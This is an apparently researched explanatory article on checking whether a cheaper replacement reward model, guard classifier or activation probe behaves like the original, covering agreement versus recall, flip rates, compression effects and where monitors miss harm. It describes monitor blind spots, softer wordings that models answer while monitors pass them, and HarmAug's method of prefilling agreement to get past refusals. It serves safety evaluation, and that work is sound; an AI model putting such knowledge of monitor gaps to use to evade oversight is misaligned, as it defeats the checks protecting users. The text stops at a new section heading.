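# Testing whether a replacement reward model, classifier or monitor behaves like the original

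## What is replaced, and what does it mean for the replacement to match?

Companies that build large language models use other models to make them safer. Some score a language model's answers during training to push it towards acceptable behaviour. Others check the finished model's exchanges with users and block or report the harmful ones. A safety component is a reward model, classifier or monitor of this sort, whose errors can let harmful behaviour through.

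Reward models, classifiers and monitors cost money to run, so developers often replace an expensive one with something cheaper. They then need to know whether the replacement behaves like the original. Running both on a large sample of ordinary traffic and counting the disagreements is a weak test, because harmful inputs are rare. A replacement can match the original on almost everything and still miss the few inputs the component exists to catch.

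### The components and their thresholds

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, higher for better responses. Developers train another model to increase that score. Reward models usually have no threshold, since training depends on which responses score higher and by how much.

A guard model, such as one from Meta's Llama Guard family, is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. As Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), Llama Guard reads either a user's prompt alone or the prompt with the response, and writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories of harm. The label is based on a probability, and an operator can choose how high the probability of "unsafe" must be before the system acts.

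Monitor is a broader term that covers anything that checks a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal states for harm. It could be a guard model in front of a chatbot, or a general-purpose language model instructed to look for, say, requests for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the second arrangement at Google DeepMind, where the language model returns a yes or no directly, with no threshold to adjust.

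An activation probe takes as input the activations of the model it monitors, not text. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each word or word fragment. The probe turns them into one score, sometimes with only a weighted sum. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, the probe flags an input when σ(f(X) + b) > τ, where X is the activations at one layer, f is the probe, b is a constant, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold.

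Lowering a threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so operators tend to set it by how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against weapons-related misuse to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot traffic. In a cascade, a component that uses little compute screens every exchange, and its flag sends the exchange to a component that uses more compute instead of triggering a refusal.

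### Why developers swap them, and for what

The usual reason for a replacement is cost. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that filtering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of answering requests. An operator pays this extra cost on every exchange, even though nearly all exchanges are harmless.

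Distillation is one way to replace a large model with a smaller one. The original model, called the teacher, labels a large body of text, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce the labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts and trains students small enough to run without a graphics processor. *HarmAug* (2024) reports that a 435-million-parameter student achieves scores comparable to those of guard models with more than 7 billion parameters.

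Pruning removes parts of a network, and quantization stores its weights with fewer bits. Fedorov and colleagues used both, along with distillation. They cut the network from 16 layers to 12, stored the weights in 4 bits, and reduced the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a guard needs. The compressed model takes up 0.4 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

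A more drastic change is to replace a language-model monitor with an activation probe. The watched model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors at their task. Finally, a vendor may release a new version of the model behind the monitor, a replacement that the operator did not design. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, observe that people judge such releases almost entirely by average accuracy.

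### Recall, agreement and ten million exchanges

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a component flags, and the miss rate is the share that it passes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Measuring any of these requires knowing which cases are harmful. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two components make the same decision. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing which cases are harmful.

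Medicine has long had the same problem with new diagnostic tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the word "sensitivity", medicine's name for recall, for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the condition. In its worked example, the new test detects 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%. A manufacturer who compares the new test only with an older, imperfect one may report only agreement, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

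Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The original flags 90 of the 100. The replacement flags only 45 of those 90 and treats every other exchange as the original did. The two disagree on 45 exchanges in 10 million, so agreement is 99.99955%. But recall has halved, from 90% to 45%, and 55 harmful exchanges get through instead of 10.

The FDA warns that overall agreement can be high while agreement on positives is very low, and asks for agreement on positives and on negatives separately. For safety components, even separate figures can still hide a failure when most flags are false positives. Suppose the original catches 90 harmful exchanges, the replacement catches only 45 of those, and both flag the same 10,000 harmless exchanges, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The replacement then repeats 10,045 of the original's 10,090 flags, so agreement on positives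 is 99.55% even though the replacement misses half of the harmful exchanges the original caught.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is no better as a measure. It falls slightly, from 99.89990% to 99.89945%, and a component that passed everything would score higher than either, at 99.999%.

F1 is less misleading. It combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In the example it also halves, but from 0.018 to 0.009, and few people would notice a change between two numbers so close to zero. Researchers compute F1 on test sets that contain a much larger share of harm than real traffic does. On the benchmark of Cruz Filho and colleagues, which has 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, 99.4% of the flags from their half-billion-parameter student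 were correct. With the same recall and false positive rate on the 10 million exchanges, about 0.02% would be correct. An F1 from such a test set mostly reflects the kinds of harm its compilers included, and a loss confined to other kinds doesn't change it.

F1 can also stay the same when a replacement catches less but raises fewer false alarms. If the original had 90% recall and 110 false alarms, and the replacement had 45% recall and 5 false alarms, both would have an F1 of 0.60. In practice, F1 can also hide a rise in false alarms. When Fedorov and colleagues compared the ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 with the compressed version, F1 on German text barely changed, from 0.851 to 0.847, while the false positive rate rose from 6% to 13.5%.

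AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, most of which no operator would use. Suppose each of the 45 lost exchanges outscores 99.95% of harmless traffic under the original but only 99.5% under the replacement. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, the original catches all 45 exchanges and the replacement misses them all, yet AUROC falls by only 0.002.

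A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests at a low false positive rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests in three wordings (indirect, direct and blunt) with the same intent, and set every monitor to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the indirect wording, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but flagged only 43% of the requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also distrust ordinary AUROC at low false positive rates, but they find recall at a single rate too noisy. They instead measure the area under the curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low rates much more weight. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms on the 10 million exchanges.

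### A disagreement can be a loss or a gain

A count of disagreements leaves open which component was right. The table sets both decisions against the truth, with the numbers from the example.

| Original | Replacement | Truth | Effect of the swap | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Flag | Flag | Harmful | None: both catch it | 45 |
| Flag | Pass | Harmful | Loss: a new miss | 45 |
| Pass | Flag | Harmful | Gain: a new catch | 0 |
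| Pass | Pass | Harmful | None: a shared miss, which comparison cannot reveal | 10 |
| Flag | Flag | Harmless | None: a shared false alarm, which comparison cannot reveal | 10,000 |
| Flag | Pass | Harmless | Gain: one false alarm fewer | 0 |
| Pass | Flag | Harmless | Loss: a new false alarm | 0 |
| Pass | Pass | Harmless | None: both rightly pass it | 9,989,900 |

Researchers who study model updates call a change from right to wrong a negative flip and a change from wrong to right a positive flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) illustrates both with image classifiers. In an example from Sheng and Lu, one version of the Qwen language model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. In security, the flips that matter most are those from a detection to a miss. *Regression-aware Continual Learning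 for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update and misses after it, and points out that attackers can reuse old malware or alter it slightly. They can presumably do the same with old jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

The negative flip rate has the same problem as agreement unless the denominator is right. The malware paper divides by all inputs, and Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs that the original model got right. Both methods give about 0.00045% in the example, whereas dividing by the 90 harmful exchanges that the original caught gives 50%.

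Differences from the original can also be improvements, because originals make mistakes. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their teacher flagged too little personal information and passed some prompts from two collections of only harmful prompts. They corrected the labels before training, adding the personal-information category to 1,711 rows. A student that learned the corrections would be better than one that copied the teacher's mistakes, even though it would agree with the teacher less.

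The ten shared misses are harder to find because both components passed them, along with 9,989,900 harmless exchanges. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by checking only the cases where two tests disagree, so some of the agreements need checking too. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges that both components passed would include a shared miss only about one time in a hundred, so the choice of cases matters as much as their number. When Karne compared seven monitors in pairs, 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent failures would predict. Distillation gives a further reason to expect shared misses, because the student learns from the teacher's labels.

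### Four standards of match

Saying that a replacement "matches" the original could mean that it gives the same score on every input, makes the same decision at the threshold, agrees with the ground truth at least as well, or has the same effect on the whole system. A replacement can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Identical scores are the strictest demand, and often a needless one. If a replacement's scores are a stretched version of the original's, in the same order, moving the threshold to match leaves every decision as it was. Reward models have a similar freedom. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of preferences, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for a prompt x is

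exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward. Adding to the reward any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone multiplies every term by exp f(x), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this, and proves also that two such rewards have the same optimal policy, meaning that the best model one could train against them is the same. Scores that are merely close on average, on the other hand, guarantee very little. If the 45 lost exchanges each fell from a score of 1 to a score of 0, the mean difference over 10 million exchanges would be 0.0000045.

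Identical decisions are a standard closer to what users and attackers encounter. But every decision depends on a threshold, and a replacement with the wrong threshold may look like a worse detector when it only needs retuning. Any monitor catches more by flagging more, so *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets a monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless items as whatever it is compared with. Cruz Filho and colleagues left every threshold at 0.5, which makes their detectors hard to compare. Their teacher caught 73.6% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 4.8%, while one student, a small text encoder, caught 77.1% with a rate of 10.3%. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the student is the better detector or just flags more prompts.

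A replacement can be about as accurate as the original and still disagree with it on many inputs. In tests on models that analyse program code, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, found students within about 3 percentage points of their teachers' accuracy that made different predictions on up to 36% of inputs. To test whether a replacement is no less accurate than the original, a developer needs labels that come from neither component. Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore derived their test labels from the public datasets behind the test set, because scores based on the teacher's labels would have measured agreement with the teacher. Before the test, the developer also needs to set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable drop in performance.

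A little algebra shows what a net figure can conceal. Let r be the original's recall, k the share of its catches that the replacement keeps, and g the share of its misses that the replacement catches. Then

change in recall = −r(1 − k) + (1 − r)g.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* uses this identity to compare a monitor with a model's own refusals, but the identity holds for any two detectors. In the example, r is 0.9, k is 0.5 and g is 0, so the change is −0.45. If the original instead catches only half of all harm, and the replacement drops half of those catches but picks up half of the misses, the change is zero. Whether the gains make up for the losses depends on what the dropped cases were, which an average over kinds of harm doesn't show. Cruz Filho and colleagues' half-billion-parameter student had a mean F1 of 0.503 over seven categories,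 against 0.556 for the teacher. Its F1 was lower than the teacher's on self-harm (0.542 against 0.684) but higher on sensitive information (0.416 against 0.389).

The effect on the whole system is the hardest standard to test, and it can give a different result from the other standards. Karne argues that flagging a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne's figures can be used to compare Qwen3Guard, a guard model, with a hypothetical replacement, a probe on the activations of Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model being protected. Both flag 1% of harmless prompts. On indirectly worded requests, the probe has a higher AUROC (0.92 against 0.85) and flags more of the harmful requests (45% against 40%), but it flags fewer of the requests that the model actually answers (22% against 26%). The gap is small, but choosing by AUROC or overall recall would mean picking the monitor that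 misses more of the answered requests.

For a reward model, the system is the training run. Accuracy usually measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still give nearly the same reward to every response that the model in training is likely to produce. Training with it can then be arbitrarily slow, and slower than training with a much less accurate one.

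## How closely do distilled and compressed models copy the original?

Distillation, pruning and quantization can all produce a model whose test scores are close to the original's, but close scores don't establish that the two models make the same decisions on the same inputs. Papers on small guard models seldom measure this agreement.

### How a student learns from its teacher

Distillation needs a collection of inputs but no correct labels for them. The teacher reads each input and gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns a list of logits z into probabilities, so that answer j receives

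σⱼ(z/τ) = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/τ).

The temperature τ is 1 in ordinary use, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a guard model's logit for "unsafe" is 4 higher than its logit for "safe". The probability of "unsafe" is 98% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 4. The verdict is the same, but the higher temperature gives more weight to the answers the teacher didn't choose. When there are many possible answers, the student can learn which wrong ones the teacher scored relatively high.

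The student reads the same input, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss

L = −τ² Σⱼ σⱼ(u/τ) log σⱼ(v/τ),

averaged over the collection, where u and v are the logits of the teacher and the student. On any one input the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. At a temperature of 1 it equals, apart from a constant, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

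Many recipes add a second loss term for the correct labels. *HarmAug* does this, which pushes its student away from the teacher wherever the teacher and the labels conflict. Cruz Filho and colleagues used only their teacher's written verdicts, without probabilities, so their students could not learn how confident the teacher was in each verdict.

Because the loss is an average, it can be low while the student is badly wrong on rare inputs. Suppose that, for the 45 harmful exchanges the replacement missed among the 10 million in the earlier example, the teacher gives a 99% probability of being unsafe and the student gives 1%. Each adds about 4.5 to the total KL divergence, but together they raise the average over 10 million by only 0.00002. Now suppose the student gives every harmless exchange a probability of 2% where the teacher gives 1%. At a threshold of 50% no decision changes, yet the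 average rises by 0.003, about 150 times as much. Correcting these small differences on harmless exchanges would therefore reduce the training loss far more than correcting the 45 missed detections.

Developers can counter this by adding more harmful text to the collection or giving it more weight. Cruz Filho and colleagues gave errors on scarcer categories more weight because, for example, only about 1,300 of the roughly 97,000 prompts in their corpus concern self-harm. When they removed the extra weight for one small student, its recall on harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26%, and its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. It also raised fewer false alarms, because it labeled almost everything safe.

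Weights only help with kinds of harm that are already in the corpus. *HarmAug* tried to add missing kinds by having a language model write 100,000 harmful instructions. The model would normally have refused, so *HarmAug* began the model's reply with a phrase of agreement. Llama Guard 3, the teacher, labelled the results. The student's mean F1 over four benchmarks rose from 0.727 to 0.736, but its F1 on one of them, HarmBench, fell from 0.838 to 0.833.

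### Students that could match their teachers and don't

The distinction between fidelity (how closely a student copies its teacher) and generalization (how well the student performs) goes back to Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They trained students only on the teacher's outputs, without correct labels, and measured fidelity as the share of test inputs on which student and teacher gave the same top answer. In many of the experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights.

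On the easy task of reading handwritten digits, a student network with enough examples agreed with a small teacher of the same design on more than 99% of test images. Agreement was lower for a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. There, teacher and student again had the same design, but agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks and the student a single one, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

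When the teacher was a single network, adding images raised the student's agreement with it but lowered the student's accuracy, which had started out higher than the teacher's. An exact copy would have the same accuracy as the original, so a distilled safety component that scores better than the original must make different decisions on some inputs.

An agreement figure also needs a baseline, because two accurate models will agree on many inputs even if neither has learned from the other. If one is right on 75% of inputs and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained more students on a separate teacher and measured how often they agreed with the first teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did, which suggests that much of the apparent copying comes from both models getting the same inputs right.

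Lack of capacity didn't explain the poor match, because students with the same architecture as the teacher also failed to match it. More and better-chosen training images helped only a little. The problem was in the training itself, since students didn't match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. In a test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. Agreement didn't improve when the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, but it rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. This shows that a student could match the teacher closely, but ordinary training from random weights didn't produce one.

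These results are mostly about images, though the team also found low fidelity on a text task, judging the sentiment of film reviews. The percentages are not good estimates for guard models, which choose between two answers instead of a hundred and so have fewer ways to differ.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested how the amount of training data affects distillation. They trained pairs of students on varying fractions of the teacher's data, with one student in each pair learning from the teacher's outputs and the other from the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with all the data, learning from the teacher added 2.1 percentage points to an accuracy of 74.4%. With a tenth of the data, it added 25.5 points to an accuracy of 35.4%. The larger the benefit, the more the distilled student's agreement with the teacher exceeded that of its label-trained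 twin. This partly revises the earlier finding, since copying now seems to account for much of the benefit, although agreement always fell short of 100%.

Examples of serious harm are scarce, so the results for small datasets are probably the ones that matter for safety. Encouragingly, a teacher helps most when the dataset is small, but the student with a tenth of the data still reached only about 61%, compared with about 77% with all of it. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that training on the teacher's verdicts alone worked less well than training on its probabilities, especially with little data.

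### How compression changes decisions while accuracy holds

A compressed model starts from the original's weights, so the experiment with blended weights suggests it should behave more like the original than a student trained from scratch does. It generally does, but its accuracy is a poor measure of how closely it matches the original's behavior.

For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, removing half of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%. But in 170 classes the change in recall differed significantly from the overall change, and among those classes the average loss was far larger than the average gain. On 2,193 of the 50,000 test images, the pruned networks' most common answer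 differed from the unpruned networks'. Quantization did less damage than heavy pruning. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers affected 119 classes, while removing 90% of the weights affected 637.

The images whose classification changed after compression were already hard. An uncompressed network got 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people looked at a sample, they judged that 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. They also found an incorrect or inadequate label on 20% of the changed images, so some of the apparent damage came from bad labels. Rare attacks that resemble harmless requests are presumably vulnerable to compression too.

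Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization schemes to chat models and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They explain the near balance between the two kinds of switch by the margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's top two answers. Quantization adds a small error to every probability, which changes the answer only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. Because there were more right answers to start with, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes related work in which quantization reduced confidence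 mostly on inputs where the model was already unsure.

The most direct evidence about a safety component comes from *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026), which quantized eight reward models to 4 bits and compared every decision with the original's. The comparison used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the reward model should score one response higher. The table gives the results for six models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family under NF4, a common 4-bit format.

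| Base model and size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 87.54% | 85.46% | 6.83% | 133 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 88.41% | 88.38% | 3.99% | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 92.06% | 91.09% | 3.58% | 68 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 93.20% | 92.29% | 2.38% | 49 | 22 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 94.91% | 94.47% | 1.24% | 25 | 12 |
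| Qwen3, 8B | 95.08% | 94.87% | 1.21% | 21 | 15 |

The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points, although 119 of its decisions changed. For the other models, more decisions became wrong than became right, and the smallest model's change in accuracy did reveal a problem. Across all the models and formats, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions changed.

A simple model accounts for most of this. Let m be the margin, here the difference between the two responses' scores, and suppose quantization adds a random error to it with standard deviation s. The decision flips when the error is large enough to push the margin past zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

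P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin half the size of the typical error flips 31% of the time, and a margin twice its size flips 2.3% of the time. In the reward models, at least 89% of flips had margins below twice the typical error. Under NF4, the share of comparisons with margins that small fell from 24.9% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% in the 8-billion one, which is why small reward models suffer more.

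The formula may not hold for guard models. It worked badly for another kind of model that Shewale and colleagues tested, language models that compare two responses and name the better one. For one of these, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, and 37.6% did. Some decisions flipped despite margins three to five times the typical error, where the formula predicts almost no flips. Guard models such as Llama Guard also write out a verdict, so they may have more in common with these comparison models than with reward models. If the formula did hold for guard models, a harmful request that the original flags with great confidence would almost always still be flagged after quantization, and a developer could concentrate on borderline cases.

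Attackers look for borderline cases. To imitate them, Shewale and colleagues took 1,260 mathematics problems with correct solutions and had a language model write three persuasive wrong solutions to each. The smallest reward model scored a wrong solution above the correct one on 5.9% of the problems before quantization and on 10.5% after plain rounding to 4 bits. Across the four models below 8 billion parameters tested this way, 146 decisions changed for the worse and 54 for the better. Quantizing a second family of reward models to NF4 reduced these errors, with 13 decisions changing for the worse and 41 for the better. Since the effect can go in either direction, testers have to measure it for each model and format.

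Developers also use reward models to pick the best of many candidate answers. The 1-billion-parameter model and its NF4 version had almost identical accuracies, but they chose different candidates out of 64 on half of 1,000 mathematics problems. Many of these differences were ties or equivalent solutions, and the final answer differed on only 4.5% of problems. That lower figure may understate how much the differences would matter in safety work, because two replies to a question about poisons might not be interchangeable in the way that two mathematics solutions with the same final answer are.

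### Reading a divergence figure

Reports on compressed models often give an average KL divergence in addition to accuracy. It measures the distance from the original directly, but it doesn't translate easily into decisions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. A decision here is the model's choice of the most likely next word or word fragment. For small changes, the share of decisions that flipped grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence:

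share flipped ≈ κ√KL.

The square root appears because a small change of size ε in the logits shifts the margin in proportion to ε but raises the KL divergence in proportion to ε². A developer therefore has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the number of changed decisions. The factor κ varied from 0.13 to 0.57 between models and texts, so an average KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of decisions had changed.

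Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The share of changed decisions was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The comparison covers compression, not distillation, but the distillation loss is also a KL divergence, so a low final loss deserves the same caution.

Neither measure shows whether the changes are losses or gains. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) counts the test prompts on which a quantized model and its original differ in correctness, and separately measures the share of those differences that are improvements. It compares 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model. Across all 28, higher KL divergence went with lower quality. Among the 17 closest to the original, which are the ones a developer would consider, KL divergence correlated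 strongly with the number of differences (0.94) but not with quality. A small divergence is therefore good evidence that few decisions changed, but not that those changes were unimportant.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested six chat models of up to about 7 billion parameters and found that ordinary quality scores were a poor guide to how quantization had changed refusals and other safety behaviour.

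### What the tests of small guard models compared

The half-billion-parameter student of Cruz Filho and colleagues appears to copy its 8-billion-parameter teacher well. Out of 600 harmless prompts, the student wrongly flagged 23 (3.8%) and the teacher 29 (4.8%), and the confidence intervals overlap. On adversarial prompts, the student's mean F1 was 0.568 and the teacher's was 0.588, a difference within the margin of error. The teacher's lead was larger on the clean prompts of a public benchmark, which produced the mean F1 scores given earlier.

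All of these figures come from scoring each model separately against 6,361 independently labelled prompts. The researchers didn't count the prompts on which student and teacher disagreed, and the totals aren't enough to work out that number. Of 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher caught 4,241 and the student 4,078. The student therefore missed between 163 and 1,683 of the prompts the teacher caught, or up to 40% of them. It missed 163 if it caught nothing that the teacher missed, and 1,683 if it caught all 1,520 prompts that the teacher missed. Both models had already run on the same prompts, so counting the disagreements would have taken almost no extra work.

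This student can be expected to disagree with its teacher on a fair number of prompts. The researchers trained it on texts of at most 128 tokens (words or word fragments), while the teacher had labelled texts of up to 512. If the harmful part of a prompt came late, the student was trained on an "unsafe" label with that part cut off. The teacher ran in 4-bit precision when it produced the labels, so the student was trained to imitate a model that was already compressed. The paper reports speed for an 8-bit version of the student, whose mean F1 on the clean prompts is 0.467 instead of 0.503. A developer who adopts that version gets the combined effect of three successive approximations.

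Fedorov and colleagues likewise report only F1 and false positive rates for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, on an internal test set. In English, its F1 was slightly higher than the ordinary 1-billion-parameter version's (0.904 against 0.899). In French, its F1 was lower (0.873 against 0.939) and its false positive rate was higher (7.2% against 1.2%). In Portuguese, its F1 was higher (0.844 against 0.798). These uneven differences suggest that it does not closely copy the ordinary version.

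It isn't clear what the compressed model should be a copy of, either. The paper's introduction names Llama Guard 2-8B as its teacher, but the section on distillation names Llama Guard 3-8B. Neither is the ordinary 1-billion-parameter version. The compressed model's false positive rate in English was 8.4%, against 4.0% for Llama Guard 3-8B. The team also fine-tuned the model while rounding its values, a method called quantization-aware training. In tests on small image classifiers, *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found that this method can preserve or improve accuracy while moving the boundary between the classes. Good scores after such training are therefore weak evidence that the model still makes the same individual decisions.

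*HarmAug*'s main results also score the student and teacher separately. The 435-million-parameter student had a higher mean F1 than its teacher, Llama Guard 3 (0.736 against 0.708). It scored lower on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (0.724 against 0.806) but much higher on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts (0.628 against 0.486). The student may well be the better guard for some services, but it is clearly not a copy of the teacher, and an operator who relied on the teacher's strength on OpenAI's benchmark would get worse results after the swap.

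If developers did compare decisions one by one, they would need a baseline here too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) supplies one. To check its labels, it ran two guard models from different developers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3-8B, on the same 200 exchanges, asking whether a chat model had refused or complied. They agreed on 186 (93%), and the 14 disagreements were split seven in each direction. Neither guard had learned from the other, so a distilled guard that agreed with its teacher on 93% of such a sample would be no closer to it than these two guards are to each other.

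### Traits that nobody meant to transfer

A student can fail to copy the behavior its developers want and still pick up other behavior from the teacher. Cruz Filho and colleagues designed their classifiers to assign several categories of harm to one prompt where appropriate, but their teacher almost never did so. In the part of the corpus meant for commercial use, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels had two categories. The generative student never assigned two categories to any prompt in the benchmark. Students with a separate output for each category learned from the same labels but assigned two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. Whether a behavior passes on evidently depends on the student as well as the teacher.

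Copied blind spots are more dangerous and harder to prove. Every model in that study caught only about 14% of harmful advice, such as dangerous medical or legal guidance. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, because models of very different sizes and designs all failed in the same way. But all the students had learned from one teacher's labels, and that teacher usually labeled such prompts safe, so copying would have produced the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require training the same students on labels from another source.

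Distilled students can also come to resemble their teacher internally, even when they are trained only on its outputs. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared image networks by checking which pairs of images each network represents as similar. By this measure, distilled students resembled the teacher more than label-trained networks did, and students that started from different random weights also resembled one another. If a developer distils two guards from one teacher and uses the second to check the first, the check may therefore be less independent than it seems. The finding is firm only for images. In language models, distilled students were often less like the teacher internally than label-trained ones were.

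## Which cases should be tested, and how many are needed?

Comparing two components decision by decision is useful only if the test includes enough cases of the kinds on which they might differ. For a guard model or a monitor, a test case is a prompt or an exchange. For a reward model, it is a pair of responses, one acceptable and one harmful, and the model catches the harm if it scores the acceptable response higher.

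### Grouping the cases

Testers can divide the harmful cases into groups, called strata, and look at each group separately. The reason is arithmetic. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and they write the overall failure rate as

Σ tᵢqᵢ,

where tᵢ is the share of demands that belong to type i and qᵢ is the failure rate on that type. For a safety component, the demands are harmful exchanges. If one type makes up 1% of them, a replacement could miss every case of that type and lose at most 1 point of overall recall.

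It makes sense to group cases by severity, because missing a request for help with a nerve agent is worse than missing an insult. Grouping by type of harm, language and length is useful too, judging by the small guards in the previous section.

Grouping cases by whether the rest of the system would already stop the request may matter more than any of these, but few evaluations do it. Karne drew eight responses from Gemma-4-31B-IT to each of the 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 requests in the blunt wording, 71 in the direct wording and 340 in the indirect wording. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in the blunt wording but answered in a softer one, two graders agreed that 297 received a harmful answer.

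The monitors were weakest on the requests that the model answered. The four guard models caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. On the indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Raising the false positive rate to 10% narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Developers should therefore measure equivalence on requests that the protected model answers. On the blunt wording, Qwen3Guard caught 99% of all the requests, including 9 of the 12 that the model answered. A replacement that missed those nine but caught all the others would lose only 1.4 points of recall, yet it would catch only requests that the model already refuses. Sorting requests into answered and refused takes a few thousand sampled responses and a judge model, and developers would have to repeat it whenever the protected model changes. Karne tested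 only single requests in English, so it is unknown how large the gap is in long conversations or other languages. Developers should still run a smaller test on refused requests, since a jailbreak may get the model to answer them.

### Showing that a difference is small

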